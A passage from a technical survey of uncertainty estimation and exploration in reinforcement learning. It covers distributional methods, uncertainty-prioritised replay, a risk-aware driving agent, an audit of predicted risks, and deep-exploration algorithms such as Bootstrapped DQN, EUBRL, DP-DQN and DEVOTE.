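Dabney and colleagues proved that repeating two steps, an exact backup for a fixed policy and then the best fit with $N$ equally weighted atoms, converges to a unique result. They also tested the update on a small windy grid with two rooms. After 10,000 episodes, the return distribution learned for the start state closely matched the returns from 1,000 simulated runs.

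### Why the spread is not a belief about the average

Dabney and colleagues state that the return distribution is not designed to capture uncertainty about the Q-value. Of the two coins in the first section, one landed heads once in two tosses and the other 1,000 times in 2,000. For both, the return distribution that fits the data best is half zeros and half ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Yet the belief about the average payout is about twenty times narrower for the second coin. Another million tosses would narrow the belief further but leave the standard deviation of the returns at 0.5.

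The spread can also be too small. If both tosses of the first coin had been heads, the fitted distribution would be a single spike at 1. In states the agent has never visited, the spread is whatever the network happens to output.

### Splitting the variance

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty with several quantile networks drawn from an approximate posterior. Let $\theta_i(\psi)$ be quantile $i$ according to network $\psi$. The total variance over networks and quantiles is then a sum of two parts:

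$$\mathrm{Var}_{\psi,i}\left[\theta_i(\psi)\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\left[\mathrm{Var}_\psi\,\theta_i(\psi)\right]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i\left[\mathbb{E}_\psi\,\theta_i(\psi)\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The epistemic part is the networks' disagreement about each quantile, averaged over quantiles. The aleatoric part is the spread of the quantiles after averaging over networks. Take two networks that each predict two quantiles:

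| | Lower quantile | Upper quantile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0 | 2 | |
| Network 2 | 4 | 6 | |
| Variance between networks | 4 | 4 | Epistemic part: 4 |
| Average of the networks | 2 | 4 | Aleatoric part: 1 |
| Variance of all four numbers | | | Total: 5 |

These figures treat the two networks as the whole posterior. If the networks are only two samples from it, their variance underestimates the posterior's on average. Clements and colleagues correct for this by using half the mean squared difference, which gives 8 in the example. They estimate the aleatoric part by the covariance between the two networks' quantiles, which is still 1.

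When the posterior is wide, a single network's spread overestimates the randomness on average. Suppose one network predicts the quantiles (2, 2) and another predicts (0, 4). Their variances are 0 and 4, which average 2, but the averaged quantiles (1, 3) have a variance of only 1. The remaining 1 counts as epistemic uncertainty, even though both networks give the same Q-value of 2. That disagreement is irrelevant to choosing the action with the highest mean. An agent can avoid counting it by taking the variance of the networks' means, which is 0 here and 4 in the first example.

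The networks also learn from one-step targets, so their epistemic estimate measures uncertainty about the target rather than the total return, as Clements and colleagues acknowledge. The estimate still helps an agent find rarely tried actions.

Their agent subtracts a multiple of the aleatoric standard deviation from each estimate and explores by Thompson sampling with the epistemic variance. They tested it on a small grid where a path along a cliff earns 4.8 on average and a safe detour always earns 4. When the agent is on the ledge, wind has a 5% chance of knocking it off. Over 30 seeds, the agent with the corrected split fell least. A version that used a single network's spread took longer to identify the detour because it overestimated the randomness. With the risk penalty switched off, the agent also beat QR-DQN over ten seeds on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. The two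 agents differed only in how they chose actions.

### Replaying what the agent can still learn

Separating randomness from ignorance can also help an agent choose which past experience to train on. In prioritised experience replay, the agent replays a stored step more often if the gap between its estimate and the target is large. A step with a very noisy reward keeps producing large gaps even after the agent has learned the average reward, so the agent keeps replaying it for little benefit.

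Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, instead use the priority

$$p = \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{\mathcal{E}+\delta^2}{\mathcal{A}}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the epistemic and aleatoric parts and $\delta$ is the distance between the target and the ensemble's average estimate. The formula comes from Bayes' rule for a normal distribution. If the belief about a mean has variance $\sigma^2$ and each observation has noise variance $\sigma_x^2$, one observation reduces the entropy of the belief, a measure of its uncertainty, by $\frac{1}{2}\log(1+\sigma^2/\sigma_x^2)$. With an epistemic part of 4, an aleatoric part of 1 and $\delta = 0$, the priority is 0.80. Raising the aleatoric part to 100 lowers it to 0.02, since one more noisy observation would reveal almost nothing.

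The team added $\delta^2$ because all the networks can agree and still be wrong. But $\delta$ comes from a single noisy target, so once the agent has learned the average, $\delta^2$ is about as large as the noise variance, and the fraction stays near 1 instead of falling to 0. The priority therefore no longer grows with the noise, but it does not vanish.

In a test on five slot machines with the same average payout but different noise levels, the usual priority led the agent to replay the noisiest machine too often. The new priority was nearly as accurate as one based on the true errors, which a real agent would not know. On 57 Atari games with three seeds, an agent with ten quantile networks that share their lower layers had a higher median score than QR-DQN and ordinary prioritised replay. It also beat an otherwise identical ensemble that used the usual priority, so the gain did not come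 from the ensemble alone. Prioritising by $\mathcal{E}+\delta^2$ without dividing by the noise did worse. Training took about 162 hours, compared with 149 for QR-DQN.

The settings may have favored the new method, because Carrasco-Davis and colleagues tuned it on five of the games while the published baselines kept their original settings. The five games included Asterix and Chopper Command, which they single out for especially large gains.

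### Evidential and conformal methods

An evidential network predicts the parameters of a belief about the return distribution without needing an ensemble. These parameters are much like the four numbers that Bayesian Q-learning stores for each action. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the entropy of this belief to measure ignorance and the entropy of the predicted outcomes to measure randomness. The design is also meant to prevent the arbitrary uncertainty estimates that ordinary networks can give for extreme inputs.

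Conformal methods adjust the predictions of an existing model. In the simplest version, the researcher widens the predicted intervals until they contain, say, 90% of the returns in held-out data. New returns from the same source then fall inside the intervals about 90% of the time, however poor the original model was. But that rate is an average over all states, so the intervals may be too narrow in the dangerous ones. A wide interval also does not show whether randomness or ignorance made it wide.

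### A driving agent with a fallback

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, used both kinds of uncertainty to decide when to stop trusting a simulated truck's policy. The 12-meter truck must cross an intersection where buildings or other objects hide some of the traffic, and give way to crossing cars. Every second it chooses to stop, cruise or go. It earns 10 points for crossing and loses 10 for a collision or near miss. The cars do not react to the truck, which makes collisions more frequent and differences between agents easier to see.

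The agent has ten quantile networks with randomized prior functions. It measures ignorance by the variance of the networks' mean returns, and randomness by the variance of their averaged quantiles. If either exceeds a limit, the truck stops before the intersection when it still can. Otherwise it follows the learned policy. The team trained each agent with five seeds and tested it on 1,000 new episodes. The table shows the results in dense traffic, with the limits as standard deviations.

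| Agent | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Quantile ensemble, no limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Randomness limit of 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Randomness limit of 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Randomness limit of 1.5 and ignorance limit of 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Adding the ignorance limit removed the remaining collisions and lengthened the crossing by less than two seconds. Tightening the randomness limit instead added 24 seconds to the crossing. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the agent remains uncertain about them.

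A separate test used cars that drove at up to 25 meters per second, compared with a maximum of 15 in training. The ensemble in this test had no return distributions, and the only limit was on its uncertainty from ignorance. Without that limit, the truck collided much more often. A strict limit reduced collisions almost to zero, but the truck ran out of time more often. The result supports using disagreement to detect unfamiliar situations, although only speed was changed. The study also did not compare the truck with one that stops equally often at random, which would show how much of the safety comes from stopping at the right moments.

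The team also trained an implicit quantile network (IQN), which takes the quantile level as an input, to maximise the average of the worst half of outcomes. This average is called a conditional value at risk (CVaR). In sparse traffic, collisions fell from 10.8% to 0.1%, while crossing time rose from 15.8 to 24 seconds. The risk was real because a hidden car could appear at any moment.

### Checking predicted risks against restarted games

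People who use return distributions often treat the predicted spread as a fact about the environment. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (July 2026) tested this assumption by restarting simulated games thousands of times from the same states.

The audit covers 33 training runs on the MinAtar versions of Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. For each game, Prasad trained QR-DQN with five seeds and C51 and IQN with three each. He collected 2,000 states per run and looked for those where the network predicts a trade-off between the two actions with the highest means. The size of a predicted trade-off is:

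$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left|\theta_i(s,a_1)-\theta_i(s,a_2)\right| - \left|\mu_1-\mu_2\right|$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two means. If one action has quantiles (5, 7) and the other (4, 6), the average distance and the difference in means are both 1, so $\Delta$ is 0. The first action is better at every quantile, and a cautious agent would choose it too. With (0, 10) and (4, 5), $\Delta$ is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4. The first action has the higher mean but a much worse bad outcome, so the choice depends on the agent's attitude to risk.

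Prasad ranked the states by $\Delta$ and picked 49 per run from across the ranking. For each state, he restarted the game 2,000 times per action, forced that action and then let the agent play on. A prediction counts as refuted if it exceeds the 97.5th percentile of the plausible values for the measured trade-off, and as confirmed if the measured trade-off is larger than sampling noise would produce.

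Two earlier attempts gave convincing but wrong results. In the first, copying a game also copied its random number generator, so all restarts played out identically and every risk looked imaginary. In the second, Prasad used only 200 restarts and a fixed threshold, and two-thirds of the predictions appeared to be confirmed because of sampling noise. The final audit gives each copy a new random seed and measures the noise separately for each state.

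| Share of the largest predicted trade-offs (top 2%) refuted | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

After correction for multiple tests, the audit confirmed none of the predictions in the 1,617 states. For each agent and game, the average correlation between predicted and measured trade-offs was between −0.11 and 0.08. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 restarts ended with the same return, yet the network predicted a trade-off of up to 0.44.

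The refutation rates alone are weaker evidence than they look, because large predicted risks are easy to refute in games with few real trade-offs. Prasad therefore shuffled the QR-DQN predictions at random among the audited states of each run. After shuffling, 81% of the largest predictions were refuted, compared with 79% before. So the networks were no better than chance at assigning their largest predicted risks to the right states.

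The audit can find real risks, as tests in control environments showed. In a ten-step corridor, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble with the same mean, and the observation shows the size of each gamble. The audit confirmed the trade-off in 143 of 147 states, and the other four had no gamble. The correlation between predicted and true trade-offs was 0.92. When the gambles were much smaller, the audit still confirmed 96 to 100% of the real ones, and the correlation was 0.89. But the corridor is an easier problem than the arcade games, because the risk lies in the next reward and the agent can see its size. In the arcade games, risk has to emerge from many later steps.

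Using the predictions to choose safer actions had mixed results. Prasad took highly ranked states where one action was measurably safer by CVaR and checked how often QR-DQN's distributions identified it. In Breakout they did so 81% of the time, compared with 44% for taking the action with the higher mean. In Seaquest the figures were 34% and 63%, so following the predicted risk was worse than ignoring it. He found no way to tell from the network alone whether following the predicted risk would help.

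Training the agent to maximise CVaR did not help. Rescaling the predictions reduced refutations, but only by shrinking the predictions until they no longer indicated any real trade-off. Averaging the quantiles of five networks helped somewhat, producing eight confirmations in Breakout but none in the other two games. The same architecture could fit the true distributions when trained on them directly, so Prasad attributes the errors to learning from the network's own changing estimates.

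The audit tests only predictions about randomness, specifically about differences in risk between two actions. It does not test whether disagreement within an ensemble measures ignorance, because Prasad audited the ensemble only as an average. The fallback for unfamiliar traffic relies on disagreement, so these results do not count against it. They are more of a concern for the truck's randomness limit and for the aleatoric part in uncertainty-prioritised replay, although both use the spread of a single action's return, which the audit did not check separately. Prasad also tested a pretrained QR-DQN on full Atari Breakout and refuted all 14 of its largest predictions, but that agent had trained without the randomness used in the test.

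### Better scores from the mean alone

C51 and QR-DQN choose actions using only the mean of the learned distribution. Even so, Dabney and colleagues report median scores across 57 Atari games of 178% of the human level for C51 and 211% for QR-DQN, compared with 79% for the deep Q-network. These are the best scores during training. QR-DQN also used a newer optimiser, which may account for part of its lead.

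DeepMind (2017) attributed much of C51's improvement to the agent's ability to model its own randomness. The audit makes that explanation less likely, at least for the MinAtar agents. Their scores were unrelated to how many of their largest predictions Prasad refuted (rank correlation −0.07). Prasad also cites *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) among earlier work showing that distributional methods can help even when the distributions are inaccurate. A high score is therefore not evidence that an agent's predicted risks are real.

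## Using value uncertainty to explore

An agent that can measure its value uncertainty still needs a rule for using it to choose actions. The rule matters most when a reward comes only after many correct steps, because an agent that explores by occasionally acting at random may never reach the reward.

### Why random deviations fail in Deep Sea

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem on Deep Sea, the treasure grid from the earlier experiments. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves down one row per step, so with $N$ rows an episode lasts $N$ steps. It reaches the bottom right corner only by moving right every time, and each move right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$. In this version, the corner holds a chest that is equally likely to contain a treasure worth $1$ or a bomb worth $-1$. The agent has two buttons,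 and which one moves it right varies at random from cell to cell. It knows the rules of the grid but has to learn what each button does in each cell and what the chest contains.

On a grid with $N$ rows, only one of the $2^N$ possible action sequences leads to the chest. An agent that chooses actions at random needs about a thousand episodes on average to reach it with ten rows, and about $10^{15}$ with fifty. An $\epsilon$-greedy agent does worse once it has learned that moving right gives a negative reward. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it moves right only 5% of the time, so on a ten-row grid it reaches the chest about once in ten trillion episodes.

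A more selective agent might try an action only if it expects a high reward or new information from the next step. This myopic exploration fails too, because once the agent knows the labels in the first cell, moving right brings a small penalty and no immediate information. In deep exploration, the agent also considers what an action will let it learn later, so it accepts a series of small losses to reach an informative state.

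| Rule | Episodes needed to learn the best policy |
|---|---|
| Always move right where the label is known | About $N/2$ on average |
| Optimism | At most about $N$ |
| Thompson sampling, one draw per episode | At most about $2N$ on average |
| Random deviations | On the order of $2^N$ |
| Myopic exploration, or none | May never learn it |

The first rule works only on this grid. The next two are general.

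### Optimism

An optimistic agent assumes that the chest holds treasure until it looks inside. It moves right wherever it knows how, and it learns at least one new label from every failed attempt.

With an ensemble, the usual version of this rule takes the action with the highest $\mu + \beta\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates and $\beta$ sets the degree of optimism. Tosatto, D'Eramo and colleagues, in *Exploration Driven by an Optimistic Bellman Equation*, object that the bonus affects only the current choice and never enters the backups, so the agent does not plan for later chances to explore. (The spread can still reflect later steps if each member learns from its own targets.) Their alternative puts the optimism into the target:

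$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \frac{1}{\eta}\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{\eta\gamma V_m(s')}\right)$$

Here $V_m(s')$ is the highest value that member $m$ of the ensemble gives to any action in the next state. If two members estimate 0 and 2, the mean estimate is 1. Without discounting or an immediate reward, the target is 1.43 for $\eta = 1$ and 1.93 for $\eta = 10$. If both members estimate 1, the target is 1 for any $\eta$, so there is no bonus when the estimates are equal.

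With Q-tables, the method learned faster than bootstrapped Q-learning on three small tasks, tested with 64 seeds. With neural networks, it beat Bootstrapped DQN on one task and matched it on another, tested with 100 seeds. But all the tables share one target, so each update multiplies the gaps between them by $1-\alpha$, no matter how noisy the rewards are. The bonus therefore acts much like a visit count and doesn't give noisy actions the extra tries they need.

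### Thompson sampling for a whole episode

How well Thompson sampling explores depends on how long the agent keeps each hypothesis it draws. Suppose the agent has learned the labels along the diagonal but not the contents of the chest. If it draws once per episode, it assumes treasure in half of its episodes and goes straight to the chest. If it draws again at every step, it has to draw "treasure" $N$ times in a row to reach it, which happens on average once in $2^N$ episodes. Q-value sampling, one of the two rules in Bayesian Q-learning, draws at every step, and Osband and colleagues conclude that it does not explore deeply.

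Thompson sampling has no advantage over optimism on this grid. In a complex problem, however, drawing one plausible value function, as Thompson sampling does, is computationally easier than finding the most optimistic plausible one.

### Information-directed sampling

Optimism and Thompson sampling both pass over actions that are useful only for the information they provide. Suppose one of eight doors hides a reward of 1, and reading a sign gives no reward but shows which door it is. A Thompson sampler never reads the sign, just as it never listens in the tiger problem. It opens the doors in random order and misses 3.5 rewards on average before it finds the right one, whereas an agent that reads the sign first misses only one.

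Information-directed sampling, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proposed, weighs the two considerations against each other. The agent chooses its actions to minimise the ratio

$$\frac{(\text{expected loss compared with the best action})^2}{\text{expected information about which action is best}}$$

Opening a door has an expected loss of 7/8 and provides 0.54 bits of information, for a ratio of 1.41. The sign has a loss of 1 and provides 3 bits, for a ratio of 0.33, so the agent reads it. The rule also accounts for noise, since a noisier observation provides less information. The denominator is hard to compute. In a task with many steps, the agent would have to work out how each observation would change its belief about the best policy, so practical versions need approximations.

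### Randomized least-squares value iteration

Thompson sampling needs a way to draw a whole value function. Randomized least-squares value iteration, which dates from 2014, does this by adding noise to the data. The ordinary version fits Q-values by regression: it predicts the rewards for one remaining step, uses the result to compute targets for two remaining steps, and so on up to the length of the episode. In the randomized version, the agent adds a random number $z_t$ with variance $v$ to each recorded reward and draws a random parameter vector $\theta^p$ from a prior with variance $\lambda$. It then finds

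$$\theta_{h+1} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_t \left(r_t + z_t + \max_{a'} Q_{\theta_h}(s'_t,a') - Q_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right)^2 + \frac{v}{\lambda}\left\|\theta^p-\theta\right\|^2$$

The agent follows the resulting Q-values for a whole episode, then repeats the procedure with new noise. In a table with fixed targets, an entry with $n$ observations has a variance of $v\lambda/(v+n\lambda)$ across draws of the noise. If $v$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the variance is 1 before any data and 0.01 after 99 visits. The values of unfamiliar actions therefore vary much more between episodes than those of familiar ones. A high random value for an untried action also enters the targets for earlier steps, which leads the agent towards that action.

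Osband and colleagues proved a bound on the regret of the version that uses tables, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks. Regret is the total reward the agent loses compared with the best policy. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $L$ episodes, the regret grows at most as $H\sqrt{SAHL}$, up to logarithmic factors. Playing four times as many episodes therefore halves the bound on the average loss per episode. No algorithm can guarantee less than about $H\sqrt{SAL}$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$, or about 7 for episodes of 50 steps. The two bounds are not strictly comparable, because the first averages over environments drawn from a particular prior and the second is for the worst environment.

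### Bootstrapped DQN

Refitting a deep network from scratch before every episode would take too long. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, instead keep several value functions and train them all continuously. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) describes the steps:

1. The network has $K$ outputs, called heads. Each starts from its own random weights and estimates a full set of Q-values.
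2. At the start of an episode, the agent picks one head at random and takes that head's preferred action until the episode ends.
3. The agent stores every step in a shared replay buffer, together with $K$ random bits $m_1,\dots,m_K$ that determine which heads may learn from it.
4. Each head learns towards its own target, which comes from its own target network. The total error for one step is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k\left(r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q_k^-(s',a') - Q_k(s,a)\right)^2$$

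5. The agent divides the gradients by $K$, so that adding heads does not enlarge the updates.

In the original experiments, the share of the data that each head received did not affect performance, which suggests the heads differed mainly because of their starting weights.

Osband and colleagues reported that Bootstrapped DQN learned faster and earned more total reward than the deep Q-network in most Atari games. In a later comparison by Janz and colleagues, Bootstrapped DQN scored lower than successor uncertainties.

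On Deep Sea, however, the agent receives no reward until it finds the treasure, and resampling data without rewards does not keep the heads' value estimates diverse. The ensembles in the 2018 tests therefore needed randomized prior functions, which maintain that diversity, to solve the large grids.

### The curse of diversity

If ten heads share one replay buffer and take turns acting, each generates only a tenth of the data it learns from. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) found that ensemble members learn poorly from data that other members gathered, and can each end up worse than an agent trained alone. The more the members differ, the less of the shared data shows what happens under a given member's own policy, but the ensemble can't explore unless they differ.

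An ensemble can therefore find rewards sooner but still learn a weaker policy from what it finds. This may be a small problem in Deep Sea, where one visit to the treasure reveals almost everything the agent needs to learn, and a larger one in games that also require precise play. This problem is one reason to look for methods that explore with a single value function.

### EUBRL

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, use one value function and a belief over environments. They argue that a bonus simply added to the estimated reward can mislead the agent, because the estimate is itself unreliable when the uncertainty is high. EUBRL gradually shifts weight from one to the other:

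$$\tilde r(s,a) = (1-p)\,\bar r(s,a) + p\,E(s,a), \qquad p = \frac{E(s,a)}{E_{\max}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the estimated reward, and $E$ is the epistemic uncertainty about the reward and next state, multiplied by a scaling factor. $E_{\max}$ is usually the uncertainty under the prior. The agent solves the average environment under its belief with $\tilde r$ as the reward, so distant uncertainty affects its present choices. For example, suppose the estimated reward is 0.8 and $E_{\max}$ is 10.

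| Uncertainty $E$ | Estimate plus bonus | EUBRL reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.8 | 10 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.82 |

At first the agent ignores the estimate entirely. As it learns, the bonus fades faster than a simple added bonus would.

Ma and Lee proved that the regret over $T$ steps grows at most as

$$\frac{\sqrt{SAT}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}} + \frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first term matches the best that any algorithm can achieve, and it dominates once $T$ exceeds about $S^3A/(1-\gamma)$. For 100 states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, that is 20 million steps. They also proved a near-optimal bound on the number of steps at which the agent's policy is noticeably worse than the best one. According to Ma and Lee, EUBRL is the first algorithm to achieve this in discounted problems without episodes, unless the agent has a simulator that it can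 query at will.

The guarantees depend on the prior. In one of the paper's examples, a prior that is confidently wrong about two slot machines can make the agent choose the worse one indefinitely. The normal-gamma belief, the kind Bayesian Q-learning uses for returns, has another problem. Its uncertainty depends on how much the observed rewards vary, so it can shrink too fast when rewards are deterministic.

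On a five-state chain with 500 seeds, EUBRL earned 3,473 on average and an older method with a variance-based bonus earned 3,465, a difference within the noise. Differences were larger on Deep Sea, with 20 seeds per grid size. Posterior sampling over environments scaled poorly even on the deterministic grid, as it did in the tests by Guo and colleagues. On a harder version with noisy rewards and random moves, EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved the task in every run. All these environments are small enough for tabular methods, and Ma and Lee leave the extension to neural networks open.

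### DP-DQN

DP-DQN explores with a single neural network. In *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, Vashishtha (2026) places the belief on the distribution that generates the data instead of on the network's weights. A draw from this belief is a weighted dataset that combines recorded steps with invented ones. Training the network on that dataset yields one plausible value function.

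Before each episode, the agent invents 50 steps with random states, actions and next states, and rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It gives them a random share of the total weight, which on average is

$$\frac{\alpha+1}{\alpha+1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the prior, set to 3 for Deep Sea, and $n$ is the amount of evidence. The share is 100% with no evidence, 50% for $n=4$ and 4% for $n=96$. The agent trains briefly on this mixture, then keeps the network fixed for a whole episode and always takes the action with the highest value.

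If $n$ were the number of recorded steps, thousands of similar failures would soon outweigh the invented steps. The agent therefore increases $n$ at each step in proportion to the gap between the target and its estimate, by at most one. This keeps exploration going, but the draws are no longer exact samples from the posterior in the theory.

| Agent on a 20-row Deep Sea grid, 10 seeds | Episodes to solve |
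|---|---|
| DP-DQN | 602 ± 104 |
| Bootstrapped DQN with random priors, 20 heads | 5,210 ± 604 |
| Belief over the last layer only | Not solved in 10,000 |
| DP-DQN without invented steps | Not solved in 10,000 |

DP-DQN also used a twentieth of the ensemble's memory and about a twentieth of its computing time. It solved the 50-row grid in 1,925 episodes, averaged over six seeds. Over 30 grid sizes, the number of episodes grew as $N^{1.45}$, so doubling the number of rows multiplied the episodes needed by 2.7, whereas the ensemble's cubic growth would multiply them by 8.

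Much of this success comes from an optimistic prior. The invented rewards average 0.5, far more than the penalty for moving right. When Vashishtha drew them from a bell curve with mean zero, the agent never solved the 20-row grid. When each reward was instead the highest of ten such draws, it succeeded in every run. Bootstrapped DQN's random priors are not optimistic in this way, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the new belief from the effect of more optimism.

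The results on another task, a ten-state chain, are weaker evidence. The invented rewards averaged 1 for the action that leads to the prize and 0 for the other, so the prior already favored the correct action. On the mountain car task, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, DP-DQN needed about 17 episodes and Bootstrapped DQN needed about 15.

### DEVOTE and three ways deep exploration breaks down

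Deep Sea gives each cell its own input, so a network can easily tell a new cell from a familiar one. In robot control, the states are continuous, and exploration based on value uncertainty has been much less reliable. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) traces the trouble to three separate failures and introduces DEVOTE, an algorithm with a remedy for each. DEVOTE uses an epistemic neural network with a random index $z$ and a fixed random prior $g$.

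The first failure is that uncertainty collapses away from the data. The usual prior is a small random network, and in a test with one input its output was close to a straight line. Two data points determine a line everywhere, so a network that learned to cancel the prior at the data also cancelled it in the gaps between them. DEVOTE instead builds the prior from random waves:

$$g(x,z) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(\omega_i^\top x + b_i)$$

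The frequencies $\omega_i$ and shifts $b_i$ are random and depend on $z$. A length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the waves vary. The prior values at two inputs have a correlation of 0.61 when the inputs are $\ell$ apart and 0.01 when they are $3\ell$ apart. Cancelling the prior at one point therefore gives almost no information about its value $3\ell$ away.

The team tested this on eight regression datasets, hiding the middle third of the data along one input at a time. The wave prior detected unfamiliar inputs better than the usual random networks or a bootstrapped ensemble. A badly predicted hidden point had an 84% chance of getting a higher uncertainty than a familiar one with the wave prior, compared with 75% for the random networks and 73% for the ensemble. However, the ensemble's uncertainty tracked the size of the errors better, with an average correlation of 0.30 compared with 0.18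 for the wave prior.

The second failure is that the prior leaks into the reward. The estimate is the sum of a trainable network $f$ and the prior $g$. Under an ordinary backup, $f$ has to learn from the altered reward

$$r + \gamma\,g(s',a',z) - g(s,a,z)$$

If $g$ is −0.4 now and 0.7 at the next step, a reward of 0 becomes 1.03 with a discount factor of 0.9. This artificial reward mixes with the real reward, and backups spread the resulting errors to other states. Universal value-function uncertainties create a similar artificial reward on purpose, but in a separate network.

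DEVOTE separates the two signals by training three networks, each on its own target:

| Network | Target | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| $b(s,a)$ | $r + \gamma\,b(s',a')$ | Expected reward |
| $c(s,a,z)$ | $-g(s,a,z)$ | To cancel the prior where there is data |
| $u(s,a,z)$ | $\gamma\left(\lvert g+c\rvert + u\right)(s',a',z)$ | Novelty that the agent can reach later |

The remainder $\lvert g+c\rvert$ is small for familiar actions and large for new ones. In the three-step chain from the section on later steps, suppose the remainder is 2 at the last step and 0 before it. The total for the first step, $\lvert g+c\rvert+u$, is then 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, which equals the correct standard deviation. But if all three steps had independent errors of ±2, the network would add their sizes and get 5.42, whereas adding variances gives the correct 3.14. O'Donoghue and colleagues showed that summed bonuses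 have the same flaw. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also tried passing back signed remainders, which can cancel out and preserve the full distribution of values, but found that absolute sizes led to better exploration.

One experiment tested the separation alone by keeping a policy fixed and comparing the learned values with simulated returns, using three seeds. On a task where a cart swings up a pole, separate training made the uncertainty estimates better at identifying unfamiliar states and more closely related to the actual errors. On Cheetah, a simulated running robot, separate training brought these improvements only for length scales of 2.5 or more.

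The third failure is that networks stop adapting. As the agent explores, familiar regions lose their novelty, and the targets for $u$ and for the exploring policy keep changing. After long training on such targets, many neurons become nearly inactive, and the agent can stall with much of the environment still unexplored. DEVOTE counters this with soft resets, which move the weights of $u$ and of the exploring policy halfway towards fresh random values every 250,000 steps. It doesn't reset $b$, so the agent keeps what it has learned about rewards.

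In a U-shaped maze without rewards, agents with stronger resets explored more of the maze, while agents without resets eventually stalled. Inactive neurons are only part of the explanation, since a moderate reset removed almost all of them and the agent still explored too little.

The complete agent has two policies. One maximises $b$ alone. The other is optimistic: it maximises the average over $z$ of $b + \beta(\lvert g+c\rvert + u)$ and chooses all the actions during training.

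### How DEVOTE performed

The experiments tested DEVOTE in five environments with five seeds each. In the three environments without rewards, the score was the share of the environment the agent visited. The other two rewarded a useful skill that led the agent into a dead end unless it explored further.

| Environment | Reward | Steps | DEVOTE's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea, 50 rows | None | 500,000 | Level with the best baseline |
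| Spiral maze | None | 5 million | Highest coverage |
| Cheetah | None | 5 million | Highest coverage |
| Four-legged robot behind a wall | Speed towards the goal, large bonus on arrival | 40 million | Highest return |
| Robot arm with a cube | Lifting the cube, large bonus at the target | 40 million | Highest return |

All the baselines build on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions that explores by keeping its policy partly random. Soft actor-critic alone explored poorly in all three environments without rewards. Random network distillation, which rewards novelty, helped in Deep Sea and Cheetah but failed in the spiral maze. Thompson sampling with an ensemble and random priors did well in the maze but achieved little elsewhere. SOMBRL, which uses the uncertainty of a learned model of the environment, was the most consistent baseline but did worse than DEVOTE in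 the maze and Cheetah.

Thompson sampling did poorly in this Deep Sea test after succeeding in earlier ones, but this test removed the treasure and measured coverage. Thompson sampling explores to find reward and isn't designed to visit every cell. Results were also inconsistent on tasks with rewards. Random network distillation was the only baseline that got the four-legged robot around the wall, but with the robot arm it explored less than plain soft actor-critic.

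The team also removed DEVOTE's components one at a time, though only in the three environments without rewards. Separate training helped in all of them. The wave prior made little difference in Deep Sea, where almost any random prior distinguishes the cells. Resets mattered most in the spiral maze, because the unexplored part keeps moving away from the agent's usual route. In Cheetah, the prior and separate training mattered more.

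DEVOTE is sensitive to the length scale of its prior. The best values were 1 in the spiral maze and 7.5 in Cheetah, at opposite ends of the range tested, and other choices reduced coverage considerably. The team chose the length scale for each environment from four values after preliminary runs, while the ensemble baseline used ordinary random networks as priors, so some of DEVOTE's lead may come from tuning. In a new environment, finding a good value would take many steps of experience.

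## Overestimated values and their correction during online learning

An optimistic agent is designed to add a bonus to its value estimates, which shrinks as data come in. Q-learning also has an unintended overestimation bias, because each backup uses the highest of several noisy estimates as the value of the next state. This bias can persist even for actions the agent has tried many thousands of times.

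### How the maximum turns noise into bias

Suppose the next state offers ten actions, all with a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a variance of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten is about 1.54 on average. That average is 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred.

Backups propagate this error to earlier actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of the preceding action is 1.38 too high. If that action is also one of ten equally good ones with independent errors of the same size, taking the maximum adds another 1.54, and the error one step further back is 0.9 × (1.38 + 1.54) = 2.63. If this happens at every step of a very long chain, the error approaches 13.8.

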